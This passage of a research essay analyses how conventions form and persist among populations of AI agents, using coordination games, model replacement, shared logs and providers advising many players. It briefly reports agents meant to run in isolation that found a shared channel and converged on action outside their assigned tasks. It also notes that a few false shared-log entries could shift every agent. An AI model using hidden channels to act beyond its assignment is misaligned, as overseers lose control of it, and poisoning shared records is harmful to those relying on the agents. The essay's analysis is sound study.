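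The speed of replacement also matters. Suppose every agent plays A, and a successor model starts by playing B but best-responds after a few meetings. If a company replaces 5 percent of the agents each week, the new agents adapt to the A-players around them, and the convention survives. If it replaces all the agents at once and clears their memories, the whole population starts at B and stays there.

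Shared records and instructions can preserve a convention when new agents replace old ones. A new agent that reads a log full of B-players will best-respond with B, just as an old agent would, and agents that follow a written instruction to play B will also play it. But if all the agents read the same ten cases from a shared log, instead of each drawing its own sample as in Young's model, seven false entries among those cases would move every agent to A at once.

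Retraining could make a convention harder to remove. If developers train a new model on what the old agents wrote while following B, the new model may prefer B before it has any memories, so clearing the log would not help. This is an inference from how models learn, not an experimental result about conventions. It is plausible because agents in the naming games agreed almost at once when they shared a strong preference.

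Designers may also not know which records their agents share. Flint and colleagues mention agents that were supposed to run in isolation but discovered a shared channel. The agents developed conventions within hours, and within days they converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

### Mistakes, foresight and payoffs

Long-run selection requires that agents can always leave a convention by mistake. A language model gives every possible word some probability, but developers often exclude the least likely words or have the model always choose the most likely one, which makes some mistakes impossible. In Flint and colleagues' equations for large populations, full agreement on a word is an absorbing state, which a population never leaves unless something disturbs it.

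Mistakes can also be too rare to matter. If ten agents each err once in a million choices, they would leave all-A about once in 5 × 10²¹ periods. *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates* (Robles, 1998) studies error rates that decline to zero over time. The starting point then loses its influence only under conditions that get stricter as the population grows. If agents keep getting more reliable, a large population may never reach the long-run distribution.

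Myopia is a better assumption for simple reinforcement learners than for language models, which can reason about what others will do. Foresight helps most between fixed partners. If a partner copies your last action, switching from B to A yields 0, 4 and 4 over three rounds, while staying with B yields 2 in each round. In a large anonymous population, one agent's switch hardly affects what others do later, so a far-sighted agent has barely more reason to switch than a myopic one.

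Copies of the same model might reason differently from the agents in the theory. An agent who believes that all the others will decide as she does would compare 4 with 2 and choose A. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound when her choice doesn't cause theirs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell a model that it faces an identical copy. This changed what the models wrote about their partner but had little effect on the average result. The tasks didn't involve a choice between a safer option and a better one, so we can't infer from them how copies would play the running example.

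The same experiment is a reason to doubt that agents always act on payoffs they understand. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded two copies of a model for naming the same thing, such as a city, the copies matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When the reward was for naming different things, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but both copies then chose the same obscure thing.

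If each agent misjudges the payoffs in its own way, the errors act much like ordinary noise, but a shared misjudgement changes the game the population is effectively playing. If all the agents believe that two A-players get slightly more than 5 instead of 4, the switching threshold drops below one half and all-A becomes risk-dominant.

Payoffs are also fixed in the standard models, but real payoffs may change in response to what agents do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose between carriers while prices, capacities and ratings adjusted. The agents' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's institutions, not on which language models took part.

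### One model advising many players

The theory assumes that nobody directs the population. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a population in which a few AI providers each advise many players. Every player follows the advice, and each provider tries to maximise its own clients' average payoff. Players meet at random without knowing who advises the others.

If a provider advises only one side of every interaction, the equilibria are those of the original game. New equilibria can arise when a provider's clients may meet each other. Shaki and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. If only one player defects, she loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. A provider with 90 percent of the players tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The other provider tells its clients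 to defect. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small provider's only 0.4, so being large is a disadvantage in this game. In a game that rewards being in the majority, the large provider's clients do better.

In the running example, a single provider that advises everyone chooses between a payoff of 4 at all-A and 2 at all-B, so coordination becomes one decision. A provider that advises a share *p* of the players can also end all-B alone if *p* exceeds one half, because clients who play A while everyone else plays B average 4*p*, which is more than the 2 they get at all-B. With 60 percent of the players, its clients average 2.4. A provider with the other 40 percent can then raise its own clients' average from 2.6 to 4 by telling them to play A too, which brings everyone to all-A.

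Obedience matters most during the change, because while 60 percent of players are at A, each of them could get 2.6 instead of 2.4 by ignoring the advice. And if no provider has more than half of the players, none gains by moving its players away from all-B on its own. The providers then have the same coordination problem as the original players, though there are far fewer of them. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) suggests that they could solve it if they were able to act together. When groups can switch jointly to their own benefit, the payoff-dominant convention prevails in symmetric two-player coordination games with any number of actions.

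Repetition makes more outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one occurs. Shaki and colleagues proved that sufficiently patient providers can sustain, at least approximately, any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than it could guarantee itself. Providers see what players did but not who advised them, so in the proof each provider in turn makes random test moves, which let the others work out who has deviated and punish it. In the running example, if no provider has more than half of the players, the sustainable outcomes include both all-A and outcomes barely better than all-B.

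Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future. Developers mostly optimise current systems to help one user at a time. An assistant that advises each user separately, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, would still recommend B to a user surrounded by people who play B.

### Predictions that could fail

A long-run prediction is hard to refute by itself, because a population that is not at the predicted convention may need more time to get there. The predictions below for the running example therefore include how long each convention should last. An observation in the last column counts against the theory only if the conditions in the first column hold.

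| Setting | Favoured convention | How long it should last | What would refute this |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many agents meet at random and make rare, independent, equally likely mistakes** | All-B in the long run, but the starting convention in practice | Exponentially longer as the population grows | Large populations leave a convention as quickly as small ones |
| **Agents on a ring respond to their two neighbours** | All-B | All-A ends soon, all-B lasts very long | Adjacent pairs of B-players usually die out |
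| **A large mixed population follows logit choice and errs more than 4.3% of the time at all-A** | All-B | All-A ends after a limited number of revisions, whatever the population size | The population stays near all-A |
| **Agents all revise together and copy what earned most in their last meeting** | All-A | All-B ends once a few A-players meet each other | The others see A earn more and stay with B |
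| **All agents switch together, equally often in each direction** | Neither, in a large population | On average, one divided by the chance of a switch | Stays become longer as the population grows |
| **Several equally common models switch as independent blocks** | All-B, if there are at least two models | Depends on the number of models | Adding agents without adding models makes stays much longer |
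| **A company replaces the model everywhere and clears all records** | Whichever one the new model reaches from a fresh start | Until the next large shock | The old convention returns more often than in new populations of the same model |
| **A company replaces the model and keeps the records** | The old one, if it is stable for the new model | Until the next large shock | Agents abandon a convention that tests found stable for their model |
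| **One provider advises more than half of the agents and maximises their average payoff** | All-A | As long as it keeps its share and its clients obey | The provider keeps recommending B |
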